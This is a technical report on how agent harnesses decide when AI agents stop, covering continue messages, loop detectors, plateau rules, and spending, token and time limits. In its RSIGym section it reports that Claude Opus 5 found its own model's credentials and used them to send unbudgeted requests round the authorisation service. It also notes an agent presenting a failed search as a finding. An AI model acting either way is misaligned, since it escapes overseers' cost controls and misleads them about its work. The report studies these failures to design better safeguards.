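A harness without a finish action, such as IterativeAgent, does not depend on the model's memory or judgement to keep the run going. It needs a budget limit because nothing else ends the run. It also gives the agent no opportunity to say that the task is impossible. That matters little in PaperBench, where the grader examines the code, but a user who relies on a closing report could receive none. The harness can avoid this by reserving a final step for the report.

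#### "Continue" messages

When a harness uses a "continue" message, the model can still try to finish, but the harness responds with an instruction to keep working. In UK AISI's harness, the message also reminds the model that it can submit finished work. IterativeAgent did not give the model that option.

A person can also send the message. PostTrainBench gives agents a fixed time to improve small language models through further training. Kirgis and colleagues quote a note on its leaderboard that someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before the time ran out. The score therefore reflects both the model and the person's prompting, and a user who left GPT-5.5 to work alone might get a worse result.

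The agent receives the same message whether it has given up too soon or finished the task. Even when the message prompts real work, it gives the agent no new information about what is wrong.

#### Outer loops

An outer loop lets each run end and then checks whether to start the agent again, as Claude Code's goal feature does. Its effect depends heavily on the stopping condition. In the GPT-5.6 Sol run, the outer loop continued until a budget ran out, regardless of the reviews. The budget limit therefore became a minimum as well as a maximum, and the agent could meet the stopping condition by spending money.

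A loop that checks the quality of the work has a different weakness, since the agent may find a way to pass the check without completing the task. The loop also needs a cap, even when the task is possible. Hogan and colleagues found that a language model told to find problems always found something else to criticise. Their agents usually resolved the substantive problems within five to ten rounds, and the remaining complaints were stylistic or unimportant.

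### Why agents stop too early

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen et al., 2025) connects early stopping with training on short runs. Suppose training cuts off every run after 30 steps and scores an unfinished task as a failure. A method that needs 50 steps never earns a reward, even if it would always work, while a quick answer at step 25 sometimes does. Training therefore makes quick answers more common, and the model may keep answering quickly when it later has thousands of steps available.

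This cause could explain why models from different developers behaved so differently in PaperBench with the same harness and time limit, but so could other differences between the models. Neither PaperBench nor the CRUX study varied the length of training runs, so their results cannot test the idea. A direct test would train copies of one model on runs of different lengths and compare when they stop on the same long tasks.

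Kirgis and colleagues propose that agents misjudge time because they learn from human writing. A person may need a day to revise a paper, whereas an agent can read and edit it hundreds of times in a few hours. The agents in their study did not seem to recognise this. The Personas agent fits this explanation, since it planned 42 hours of exploration, a sensible schedule for a person, but did what it considered enough in five.

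If this explanation is right, a minimum in hours may measure the wrong thing. An agent that works quickly might explore thoroughly in five hours, while one that spends most of its time waiting for jobs might explore very little in 48. The Personas agent's exploration was too narrow because it looked properly at only one of its three planned methods, however long that took. A poor sense of time also can't fully explain the GPT-5.6 Sol run, in which the agent mismanaged its money.

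Lost instructions are another plausible cause. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early on and later ignored them. The agents also broke unrelated rules. Both papers exceeded the length limit, and one agent never used a paid review that its instructions told it to obtain. The researchers attribute this partly to long histories being summarised. A fault in OpenClaw may have made it worse by forcing 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, each of which erased some of the agent's history. But the two papers had similar flaws even though the number of resets differed.

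The GPT-5.6 Sol run is stronger evidence that lost instructions are only part of the problem. Its harness put nearly all the instructions in a file that the agent read on every turn, but the agent still ran experiments too small to answer the question. Reminders can help an agent comply with a rule, but it also needs the judgement to carry out the rule well.

How much an agent reasons before each action may also matter. In the two CRUX pilots, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and returned papers within a few days. In the main runs, with reasoning set to extra high, it kept working until closer to the deadline and produced better papers. Kirgis and colleagues also revised the harness between the pilots and the main runs, so they can't attribute the whole change to reasoning.

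These causes call for different remedies. If the agent has lost an instruction, re-sending it can help. If the agent misjudges how long actions take, giving it estimates might help. If training produced the habit of stopping early, blocking the finish action may suppress the habit without teaching the agent how to use the extra steps. Search agents that leave permitted tool calls unused may also not know what their budget allows.

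### When a minimum helps and when it buys padding

A minimum-effort requirement helps an agent that underestimates its chances of success, as in the earlier worked example. The results for o1 and o3-mini are consistent with this, because both made progress they would otherwise have missed.

A minimum can also help when early work yields no results but makes later work more effective. In AlphaLab, Hogan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to design small language models that could train in 20 minutes. The full system had a stage for studying the data before running any experiments, and its best model had an error of 0.970 on their measure. Without that stage, the error was 1.091. They ran the shortened version only once, but five repetitions of the full system's experimental phase ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, so the difference is larger than the variation they observed. The stage had to produce a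 written report and notes for later agents, so it is harder to satisfy by waiting than a minimum number of hours would be.

Repeated attempts are useful when a reliable score identifies the good ones. On the same task, a single attempt by GPT-5.2, with one retry, reached 1.248, while a simple loop that tried 50 changes and kept only the improvements reached 1.020. Only three of the 50 changes helped, so an agent that stopped after a few failures could easily have missed them.

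A long run can be worthless without a reliable score, because more rounds of work give the agent more opportunities to follow a bad measure. Hogan and colleagues also tried a smaller model, GPT-5.1-mini, which failed to calculate the error measure correctly. It ran 33 experiments with unusable results and identified the mistake in its notes only after using up its budget. In ENVOPT, the agent had no answer key and sometimes judged its changes by answer length or keyword matches. Li and colleagues found that this often reduced performance on new tasks.

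Even with a good score, more attempts of the same kind eventually stop helping. In the image-recognition project by Safdar and Saadeldin, one early change produced about 80% of the total accuracy gain on the first dataset. The first phase then ended with 12 consecutive experiments that failed to improve on 95.1%. In the next phase, the researchers gave the agent access to scientific literature and encouraged changes to the code itself, and accuracy rose to 96.6%. They changed several things at once, so they can't say which one helped. Still, a minimum-effort requirement that only prolonged the small adjustments would probably have achieved less than giving the agent something new to try.

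How to measure minimum effort depends on the task. A debugging agent might be required to propose three different explanations of the fault, each with a test that could rule it out. A research agent might be required to compare several methods on a dataset large enough to distinguish them. A verifier still needs to confirm that the explanations differ or that the comparison took place, because an agent could otherwise report work it had not done.

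An agent also needs a way to report failure. The CRUX agents had to produce a paper, and Kirgis and colleagues think this requirement may have led the TabPFN agent to present its failed search as a finding. A harness could let the agent report failure once it has met the minimum, or sooner if the agent can show that the task is impossible, for example because a necessary password is missing. Otherwise the agent may have to either pad its work or falsely claim to have finished. The experiments in PaperBench and CRUX did not measure whether a minimum makes such false claims more common.

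## Searching without progress, and rules that detect it

A minimum-effort requirement prolongs hopeless runs as well as promising ones, so a harness also needs a way to detect when a run has stopped making progress. Endless search has at least three causes. The program around the model may contain a loop with no guaranteed exit. The agent may repeat one failing action, or it may try something different at every step without getting closer to its goal.

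A developer can find a missing exit by reading the code before the agent runs, and a harness can detect exact repetition by comparing each action with earlier ones. Varied but fruitless work is much harder to recognise, because each step looks reasonable on its own.

### Loops in the program's structure

Hou and colleagues searched published code for "infinite agentic loops", which are paths through a program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit. One example is in LiteRAG, a program that prompts a model for a plan and prompts it again whenever the reply has the wrong format. LiteRAG has no cap on retries, so it would repeat this forever if the model never got the format right.

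Their tool, IAL-Scan, examines a program without running it. It first translates the code into a common list of model calls, tool calls, conditions, limits and additions to the history. This step matters because many agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, create loops without a visible loop command. For example, a developer may connect two agents, and the framework then passes control back and forth between them.

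IAL-Scan turns the list into a graph and finds every group of operations that can form a loop. It keeps the groups that can repeatedly make a costly call or enlarge the history, and checks whether a limit covers the whole repeated path. For example, a cap of ten steps on one agent does not limit an outer loop that keeps restarting it. Finally, a language model removes candidates that look harmless.

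In 6,549 repositories of Python agents, IAL-Scan found 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74. Hou and colleagues reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects. The other six had a limit that IAL-Scan had missed. The most common patterns were retries without a cap (17 loops), tool calls that continue for as long as the model requests them (16), and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

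The confirmed loops affect fewer than 1% of the projects, but the true share is higher because IAL-Scan missed seven loops that reviewers found by checking alerts from two other methods. The reviewers confirmed loops by reading code, so the count doesn't measure how often these programs loop uncontrollably when run or how large the resulting bills are.

A hard cap prevents such loops, but it does not help when an agent spends all its permitted steps on useless work. Hou and colleagues excluded cases of this problem that left no trace in the code.

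### Repeating the same action

*DeLoop* (2026), a study of repeated actions in long runs, describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent had one tool for finding an unvisited server and another for marking a server as visited. It searched three times without marking anything, so it received the same coordinates each time.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector for this pattern. The harness converts the name and arguments of each tool call into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical calls, and looks for repeats among the last 20 hashes. The developers added this check after watching agents repeatedly try to read a file that did not exist. The check catches the pattern within three repetitions, while their older safeguards, such as a cap on steps and a counter of consecutive file reads, took many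 more steps to react.

Useful repetition can also set off such a detector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that counts any two identical calls within a set number of steps as a loop. That formula would flag the successful auth.ts run, because the agent ran the same tests before and after its repair. The guide also suggests waiting for several repeats, which would not flag that run but would still flag one that needed five rounds of repairs and tests.

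*DeLoop* counts a call as a repeat only if it also returns the same result as before. This definition does not flag the auth.ts run, because the second round of tests gave a new result. But if those tests had shown the same three failures, it would have treated them as adding no information, even though the agent would have learned that its repair did not work. An agent that checks on a slow job and keeps getting the reply "running" would also count as looping.

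A stuck agent can get past both kinds of check by changing details that don't matter, such as searching for "auth error", then "auth errors", then "error in auth".

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the harness does next. Ending the run may leave the task unfinished, while a warning only adds one message. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system for analysing DNA-sequencing data whose response falls between these. It sends a message that pushes the model to summarise its work. The system sent this message 14 times in six sessions, and it stopped the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the model continued until it reached the cap on calls. A false alarm in this system could lead the model to write a final summary before the work is finished.

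### Agents that recognise useless results and keep searching

Comparing calls cannot catch an agent that writes a new query every time. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a search tool that they could break on purpose to test whether agents fail to notice that their results are useless, or notice and continue anyway.

The agents answered questions that required combining two facts. For each question, an agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts it needed. It could take up to eight actions, including its final answer. To simulate a failure, the researchers replaced a search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question.

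The experiment used six versions of the tool. One worked throughout, one failed throughout, three recovered after one, two or three failures, and the last broke down from the third result onwards. An agent that gave up at the first bad result would therefore miss some questions it would have answered by continuing, while one that never gave up would waste its whole budget on others.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether that result was useful or useless. They then discarded the copy so the question could not influence the run, a method they call the side channel. When asked this way, models called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most models also recognised a needed paragraph as useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they were not simply calling everything useless. The rate for the small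 model Qwen2.5-7B was only 57%.

Most models rarely acted on these judgements. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B gave an answer on 1 of 292 questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B did so on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered only 1 of 284 such questions on its own, but it was right on 114 when the harness made it answer at that point.

An agent might identify results as useless and still predict that the next search will succeed. Qwen3-8B overestimated what further searching would achieve, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances of answering correctly straight away. The models also didn't act on their estimates. When Llama 3.1 8B's estimates favoured answering immediately, it answered at only 32 of 595 opportunities.

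### Separating evidence from elapsed time

An agent that stops after many useless results may not be stopping because of them. If the tool fails from the start, the fifth useless result in a row is also the fifth result overall, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action, whatever the results, would appear to be responding to the failures.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare histories of the same length. Suppose an agent has received five results and judged them as follows:

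| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 | Result 5 | Current useless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | Useless | Useless | Useless | Useless | Useless | 5 |
| History B | Useless | Useful | Useless | Useless | Useless | 3 |

If the agent answers at this point in 40% of histories like A and 10% of histories like B, the time-matched contrast is the difference, 0.30. An agent that decides when to stop based only on time would answer equally often in both, so its contrast would be zero. The actual measure combines decisions after three to six results and excludes the final action, when the agent must answer or fail.

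All four open models had a negative contrast when they worked without help, from −0.02 to −0.11, meaning they were slightly more likely to answer in histories like B. That can be reasonable, because the agent has found something useful in B, so the researchers also estimated the effect of the useless run separately. In the three smallest models, each additional useless result lowered the chance of answering by 0.01 to 0.02, so more evidence of failure did not make these agents more likely to stop.

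### Telling agents to stop and making them stop

Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents information they might have lacked. One prompt allowed them to answer from their own knowledge. This made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but indiscriminately. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model still answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

Another prompt added the eight-action budget, a countdown and a warning that an unanswered question counts as wrong. With this prompt, the three smallest models answered much more often, but when the tool was failing they gave 51–79% of their answers at the last possible action.

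A third prompt told the models to stop searching and answer from their own knowledge after five consecutive useless results. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B followed this rule to some extent, with contrasts of 0.09 and 0.08, while the two smaller Qwen models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Showing the three smallest models a running count of the results they had judged useless did not help them stop based on that count.

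In the enforced version, the harness counts the side-channel judgements itself. After five judgements of useless in a row, it removes the search actions and leaves only the final answer. The contrast for the four open models necessarily rose, to between 0.33 and 0.37, because the harness now made the decision. The effect on success was less predictable. The table shows the share of 300 questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over the six versions of the tool.

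| Model | No help | Told the budget | Told the rule | Rule enforced | Told the budget, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Enforcing the rule worked better than stating it for every model in the table. Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved, from 50.1% without help to 59.8% with the enforced rule. The gains were largest in cases where the tool never worked, with Haiku rising from 0% to 38%.

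Part of the improvement came from the models answering at all. When the harness replaced the model's judgements with random ones at the same average rate, the three smallest models scored only 1.1 to 2.9 points lower than with their real judgements. The rule raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 4.5 points, and about a quarter of that gain came from the timing of its judgements.

Qwen2.5-7B also shows that one agent can make both stopping errors, giving up too soon in some searches and continuing too long in others. Without help, it answered at 34% of decision points after one or two failed results but at only 2% after four or five. Telling it the budget reduced the early answers, and the enforced rule ended the late searches, which is probably why it gained so much from the combination.

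Telling a model its budget worked about as well as the enforced rule for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and better for Qwen2.5-7B. To distinguish the two approaches, the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions. When the tool was failing and the three smallest models knew the budget, they typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. Llama 3.1 8B's tool calls rose from 7.0 to 14.4 per question, while its success rate went from 5.7% to 5.0%. Under the enforced rule, it still typically answered at the sixth action, and its tool calls barely changed, from 5.1 to 5.2. A deadline can therefore produce a good success rate even when almost all the searches before it are wasted.

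Telling agents in the prompt that each call deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1 had mixed effects. The three smallest models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, regardless of the evidence, and scored 66.3%, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule on the same 200 questions. The size of this lead is uncertain because changes in how the harness read the model's replies favoured the penalty condition.

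### What the enforced rule leaves out

The study scored a wrong answer the same as no answer, so a forced guess could not lower the score. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results, 170 of its 284 attempts were not correct. If users receive such guesses with no sign that the search failed, the rule replaces many visible failures with wrong answers. The agents had no separate action for reporting failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent that cannot finish a task explain why, report what it completed, and save its progress so that the work can resume.

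The threshold of five also suits this test. The tool never recovered after more than three failures, so five in a row was strong evidence that further searching was pointless. When Zhang and colleagues let the tool recover after five failures instead, the rule stopped the agents just before the tool began to work. Success fell from 41.0% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.7% to 29.0% for Qwen3-32B. A developer therefore needs some idea of how long real failures last before choosing a threshold.

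Most of the tests used small open models, and all involved short question-answering or fact-checking tasks with simulated failures. The basic pattern held on 300 new questions and on the fact-checking task, but stronger models may behave differently. Only Claude Sonnet 5, tested on 100 questions, partly responded to accumulated failures without prompting. It still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 failing-tool questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The rule raised its success on a failing tool from 40% to 51%, but the average gain over all six versions was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

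Reasoning mode did not solve the problem for Qwen3-32B. It raised the share of questions that the model answered from memory when given a failing tool from 11% to 97%, but the model answered this way whether or not failures had accumulated. When the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before receiving any real result on 47% of questions.

A simple program can supply the count without a separate model call for each judgement, by searching the agent's own reasoning for phrases such as "not relevant". This worked for three of the four open models, with success within one point of the original rule. It did not work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote down a judgement.

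An even simpler detector classed a result as useless if fewer than a quarter of the question's main words appeared in its first 400 characters. It worked about as well as the agent's judgements when the bad results came from unrelated questions. It was more likely to miss pages that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. With such pages, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 14% of questions when the rule used the model's own judgements, but only 6% when it used word overlap.

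### Plateaus in a score

If each attempt receives a score, the harness can detect a plateau. It records the best score so far, counts the attempts since that score last improved, and stops the agent when the count reaches a limit called the patience.

The right patience depends on how rare improvements are. In the AlphaLab experiment on a small language model, only three of 50 changes helped. If every change has a 6% chance of helping, independently of the others, a harness that stops after ten attempts in a row without improvement would stop before finding the first one 54% of the time. Reducing that risk below 5% would require a patience of 49 attempts, nearly the length of the whole experiment.

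A plateau may also mean that the agent has exhausted one approach rather than the task. Ending Safdar and Saadeldin's image-recognition project at its plateau, for example, would have prevented a later gain of 1.5 points in accuracy. A false alarm would do less harm if the rule prompted the agent to change its approach instead of ending the run.

A flawed score can keep the detector from ever stopping the agent. If a judge prefers longer answers, an agent that adds a paragraph each round appears to make steady progress. Random variation in the score can also look like improvement and restart the count of rounds without improvement.

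### Changes in meaning between drafts

A harness can avoid the expense of scoring by checking whether the agent's drafts are still changing. Shrivastava (2026) tested this in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, using up to six rounds in which one agent wrote an answer and another criticised it.

After each round, a small model converts the draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the draft's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The distance between two drafts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is zero when the directions are the same. The harness stops after two consecutive revisions that are each less than 0.06 from the previous draft. It waits for two because a large revision might follow a single small one.

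One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer was no. The first four drafts were 16, 82, 110 and 162 words long. The distances between consecutive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the rule stopped the writer at the fourth draft.

Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 test questions and then applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so differences in the rules' results could not come from differences in the drafts. A language model scored the drafts from 0 to 1, mainly on relevance and agreement with the source documents.

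| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | Same | 0.670 |
| Meaning settles | 3.9 | 38% fewer | 0.666 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | 0.671 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | 86% fewer | 0.700 |
| Meaning settles, score stops rising or critic approves | 2.4 | 129% more | 0.666 |
| Best draft, chosen by score | 2.7 | 170% more | 0.785 |

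The meaning-based rule saved tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but always stopping after three rounds saved more. The rule that also checked the score stopped sooner but used the most tokens of any practical rule, because the judge had to score every draft. Relying on the critic's approval saved no tokens, since those runs lasted all six rounds.

The best-draft row suggests that choosing the right draft could matter more than stopping at the right time. But Shrivastava used the same noisy scores both to choose the best draft and to measure its quality. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so some of the apparent gain is probably an artefact. The questions also had short answers that often needed only one draft, so revision had little chance to help.

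A draft can settle on the wrong answer. If the writer had repeatedly answered "yes" to the cypress question, the distances could have shrunk in the same way. A small but decisive correction, such as adding "not" or changing one digit, may barely alter the embedding, so the rule could stop the agent just as it begins to correct itself. An agent that keeps rewording its answer can keep the distance high without improving anything.

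### More attempts in return for progress

The detectors above end a run when progress stops. *Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026), a harness that saves tools and instructions from earlier tasks for reuse, also extends the budget when progress continues. It measures progress by how far an attempt gets through an ordered plan, rather than by the agent's own assessment. An attempt that fails at step four counts as progress over one that failed at step two, even if no tests pass yet.

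Each task starts with three attempts, and the harness adjusts the number as follows:

- It adds up to two attempts when the agent reaches a step that no earlier attempt reached.
- It adds one when the failure signature, a record of how the attempt failed, changes.
- It stops after two consecutive attempts with the same failure signature, or when the agent repeats a patch, meaning a proposed change to the code.
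- It never allows more than five attempts.

On 30 programming tasks based on real software repairs, Phronix averaged between 1.05 and 1.91 attempts on tasks it solved, depending on the model and how much knowledge it had already stored. On tasks it failed, it averaged 2.67 to 3.23. Devarajan and colleagues compare these figures with five attempts for an ordinary harness, but they measured only one attempt with that harness and assumed the other four. They also didn't test the attempt rule separately from the stored knowledge. Phronix stopped fairly early on tasks it failed, but the results don't show how many of those tasks it would have solved with more attempts.

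This rule can allow more attempts to an agent that isn't making real progress, such as one that advances through the steps of a bad plan or makes a series of careless changes that each break the program in a new way.

False alarms are likely when different repairs fail for the same outside reason. Phronix sometimes solved two tasks involving astronomy software on a later attempt, but never on the first when it used its stored knowledge. Devarajan and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the test environment, which the agent had to discover before its repair could work. If that fault had caused two identical failures in a row, the rule would have ended a task that the agent could solve.

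## Enforced budgets and their effect on task completion

An agent can get past any detector of wasted effort, so a harness also needs a budget limit that applies whatever the agent is doing. The harness can enforce this limit by counting, without judging the agent's progress. The developer must choose what the harness counts, when it checks the total and what it does at the limit. Poor choices may stop a run just before it succeeds, or let it spend far more than the developer intended.

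### What each unit bounds

| Unit | What a limit on it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | How many times the model goes through the loop | The size of each step, including any long job it starts |
| Tool calls | The load on outside systems | Long reasoning between calls, and price differences between calls |
| Tokens | How much text the model reads and writes | Charges for tools and computing, and price differences between models |
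| Money | The bill for everything the harness can price | Anything without a known price, and delay |
| Elapsed time | How long the user waits | How much the agent spends in that time |

A step limit is easy to enforce but a poor guide to cost, because the model reprocesses a growing history at every step. In an example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, a step costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by the hundredth, as reported by the cybersecurity news site SC Media. If the cost per step rises steadily, 50 steps cost about $6 and 100 steps cost about $25, so doubling the step limit roughly quadruples the bill.

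How much work a token limit allows depends on which tokens the harness counts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes tests on unsolved mathematics problems in which each attempt may use up to one million output tokens, the tokens the model writes. Other harnesses also count the tokens it reads. An agent that takes 100 steps, reading 50,000 tokens of history and writing 1,000 tokens at each, uses a tenth of a million-token output limit. It also reads five million tokens, and the provider charges for those too.

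A spending limit combines model and tool costs in one figure, provided the harness knows the prices. *Budget*, part of the manual for the software company Docker's harness, warns that models without a listed price add nothing to the total. A company that runs its own model could therefore set a $5 limit that never takes effect. The harness displays a warning in this case, and the developer can enter a price by hand.

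A time limit must also specify which time counts. Docker counts only the time the agents spend working, because otherwise the budget could expire while the user is away. Neither working time nor clock time is a good measure of spending, because an agent can start many paid jobs in a minute or wait an hour for one cheap reply. Developers therefore often combine limits and end the run when it reaches any of them.

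### Checking before and after spending

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to add up usage after each step and stop the run once the total exceeds the limit. Docker's harness works this way. Because it checks only between steps, a run can exceed the limit by as much as the current step uses, and an hour-long tool call will finish even if the time limit is ten minutes. Docker advises developers to set limits with some headroom.

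The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking the budget before each call instead of sending alerts afterwards. It also recommends putting the checks outside the agent's own loop, so that a manipulated prompt cannot make the agent skip them.

Even a check before each call can let a run exceed its budget when several calls run at once. Suppose a run has $10 left, and four subagents each request a call that could cost up to $4 but will cost $3. If the harness deducts the cost only when a call finishes, all four requests pass because the balance is still $10. The calls cost $12, so the run overshoots by $2. With 20 subagents, it would overshoot by $50.

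To prevent this, the harness can reserve each call's maximum cost before the call starts and return whatever it does not use. In the example, two calls reserve $8, and the other two wait because only $2 remains. When the first two finish, the harness returns $1 for each, which brings the balance to $4, enough for one more call. After that call, $1 is left and the harness refuses the last request. The run makes three calls for $9, and it would stay within its limit with any number of subagents.

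To reserve budget for a call, the harness needs an upper bound on the call's cost. For a model call, it can calculate this from the input length and the maximum response length. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a call with 200,000 input tokens and at most 20,000 output tokens costs no more than $1.50. A training job has no built-in maximum, so the developer has to set one or make the harness stop the job when the reserved amount runs out. If the maximum is much too high, the harness refuses calls that would have fit within the budget.

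Subagents create a similar problem if each has its own allowance. A main agent and nine subagents with $10 each could spend $100 under what the developer believed was a $10 limit. In Docker's harness, agents that name the same budget share it, but one subagent can then use up what the others need. The developer can also give each subagent a smaller budget of its own, but the harness stops the whole run, including the other subagents, when any of these budgets runs out.

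AWS recommends a limit on each cycle of the agent's loop to catch runaway loops, a limit on each task to catch excessive work on one request, and a daily limit to catch high use spread over many tasks. As the daily total approaches its limit, AWS suggests slowing requests instead of cutting them off. Slowing requests suits a busy day when every agent is doing useful work, but a runaway session needs to be cut off because slowing it only delays the waste.

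### How RSIGym enforces a budget

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a research environment that enforces a monetary budget. An agent tries to improve another AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In the main experiments, the agent may change the system's training data, training settings and harness. The agent works on an ordinary computer and sends expensive work to five shared services, which train models, run them, provide answers from stronger models, score the results and rent out isolated computers.

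A paid request goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the request with a key that belongs to its run. The platform keeps the passwords for the companies that supply the computing.
2. The service asks a central authorisation service whether the key permits the request and whether any budget remains.
3. If the answer is yes, the service does the work. A training job reports its accumulated cost as it proceeds.
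4. When the work finishes, the service reports the cost, and the authorisation service adds it to an itemised ledger.
5. Once the budget is exhausted, the agent can make no more paid requests, and the platform also stops any training in progress.

The agent can see its balance at any time, so its task includes deciding how to divide money between data, training and tests. It can also run several jobs at once and cancel unpromising ones early. The platform charges for jobs when they finish, and Meng and colleagues don't describe any reservation of funds beforehand, so several jobs that start together could in principle exceed the limit. Stopping training in progress reduces this risk for what may be the largest jobs.

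The services also keep records that don't depend on the agent's account. For example, GPT-6 Sol submitted systems for two benchmarks without completing a single test of either. If it had reported otherwise, the evaluation service's records would have shown that the report was false.

The budget was usually $500 per run. Meng and colleagues paid separately for the agent's own reasoning and for the final scoring of its system, so the total cost of a run could be well above $500. Because the scoring was paid for separately, an agent that spent its whole budget could still receive a score.

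The separate payment for reasoning also created a way around the budget. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model in its working environment. It wrote scripts that used them to send requests to about 14 models and compared its balance before and after each request. The balance did not change, and the authorisation service could not refuse the requests because they never passed through it. A separate monitoring agent noticed the scripts, and Meng and colleagues stopped the run after 15 successful requests. These had cost only about six cents, but the budget system would not have prevented the agent from sending thousands more.

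### What happens at the limit

| Response at the limit | Partial work | Record of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate termination | Saved files may survive, but unfinished jobs and unwritten conclusions do not | Needs a label that distinguishes the cut-off from an ordinary ending |
| One last turn to report | The agent can explain what it found and where it left it | Includes the agent's account, which still needs checking |
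| Saved state for resumption | Survives if the harness saves the files, the history and any running jobs | Has to carry earlier spending into the resumed run |
| Request for more | Stays in place while the agent waits | Has to show the original limit and every extension |

Docker's harness terminates the run and writes its own message, such as a statement that the run used $0.0312 of a permitted $0.0300. It records the reason for stopping separately from the test result. In Docker's sample record, the run exceeded its budget but passed its test. A developer who counted every cut-off as a failure would misclassify this run. Similarly, a limit of three steps would make the successful auth.ts repair look like a failure.

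A run in RSIGym does not have to end when the money runs out. The agent's reasoning is not charged to the budget, so the agent can presumably still compare its existing results and submit its best system.

Other harnesses give the agent one last turn. *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches long histories of earlier work for information another agent needs. It stops when it judges that it has found enough or when it reaches its action limit, and a final step then assembles the evidence without further searching. The harness should also tell the receiving agent why the search stopped. Otherwise, that agent may mistake an interrupted search for a complete one and conclude that missing information does not exist.

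The harness has to reserve enough budget for this last turn. The model has to read the whole history to write a full report, so the turn is likely to be one of the most expensive in the run. In OWASP's example, the hundredth step costs 50 cents, so the search would have to stop with at least that much left. The agent also can't run new checks during this turn, so if it never tested its final edit, it has to disclose that for the report to be honest.

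Saving a stopped task's state avoids repeating work, but it can weaken the limit. Docker's budget covers a whole session, however many messages the user sends, and a new session starts with a new budget. A user who restarts a stopped task in a new session can therefore use the full budget again. Limiting the whole task would require tracking its usage across sessions.

Docker's harness asks the user whether to continue when an agent reaches a step limit, but the user has to change the configuration file to extend a budget. The extra effort makes it less likely that someone will approve more spending out of habit. A person who does consider a request will often rely on the agent's own account of how close it is to finishing, so an overoptimistic agent could obtain one extension after another. The final record might then show a success without showing that it cost three times the original limit.

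A cap on the length of a single response can also end a run by accident. In one of the RSIGym experiments, Opus 5 worked on an existing harness called DSH and found that an agent could stop when its output was cut short. Opus 5 changed the harness to continue after a cutoff, preserve background programs that tasks needed, and require checks before the agent finished. The success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 30.3% to 40.8%. The three changes were made together, so the result does not show how much the accidental stops had lowered the success rate.

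### What $300 buys on an unsolved problem

The effect of a limit on completion is easiest to see when success is unambiguous. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested agents on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures he considered important and difficult. The agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A run ended when the agent produced an accepted proof, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

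Five models each attempted every problem once. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A limit of $200 per attempt would have reduced the cost of the Astra run by about a third and left it with no solutions.

The $300 limit did not work as intended for Astra. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that had cost $300 or less, which excluded a third solution that had cost $405.

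The correction can't undo every effect of the error, because the tool that showed Astra its remaining budget also used the wrong prices. When Astra had spent $300, the tool showed about $140 left. Astra might have worked differently if it had known that its money was gone.

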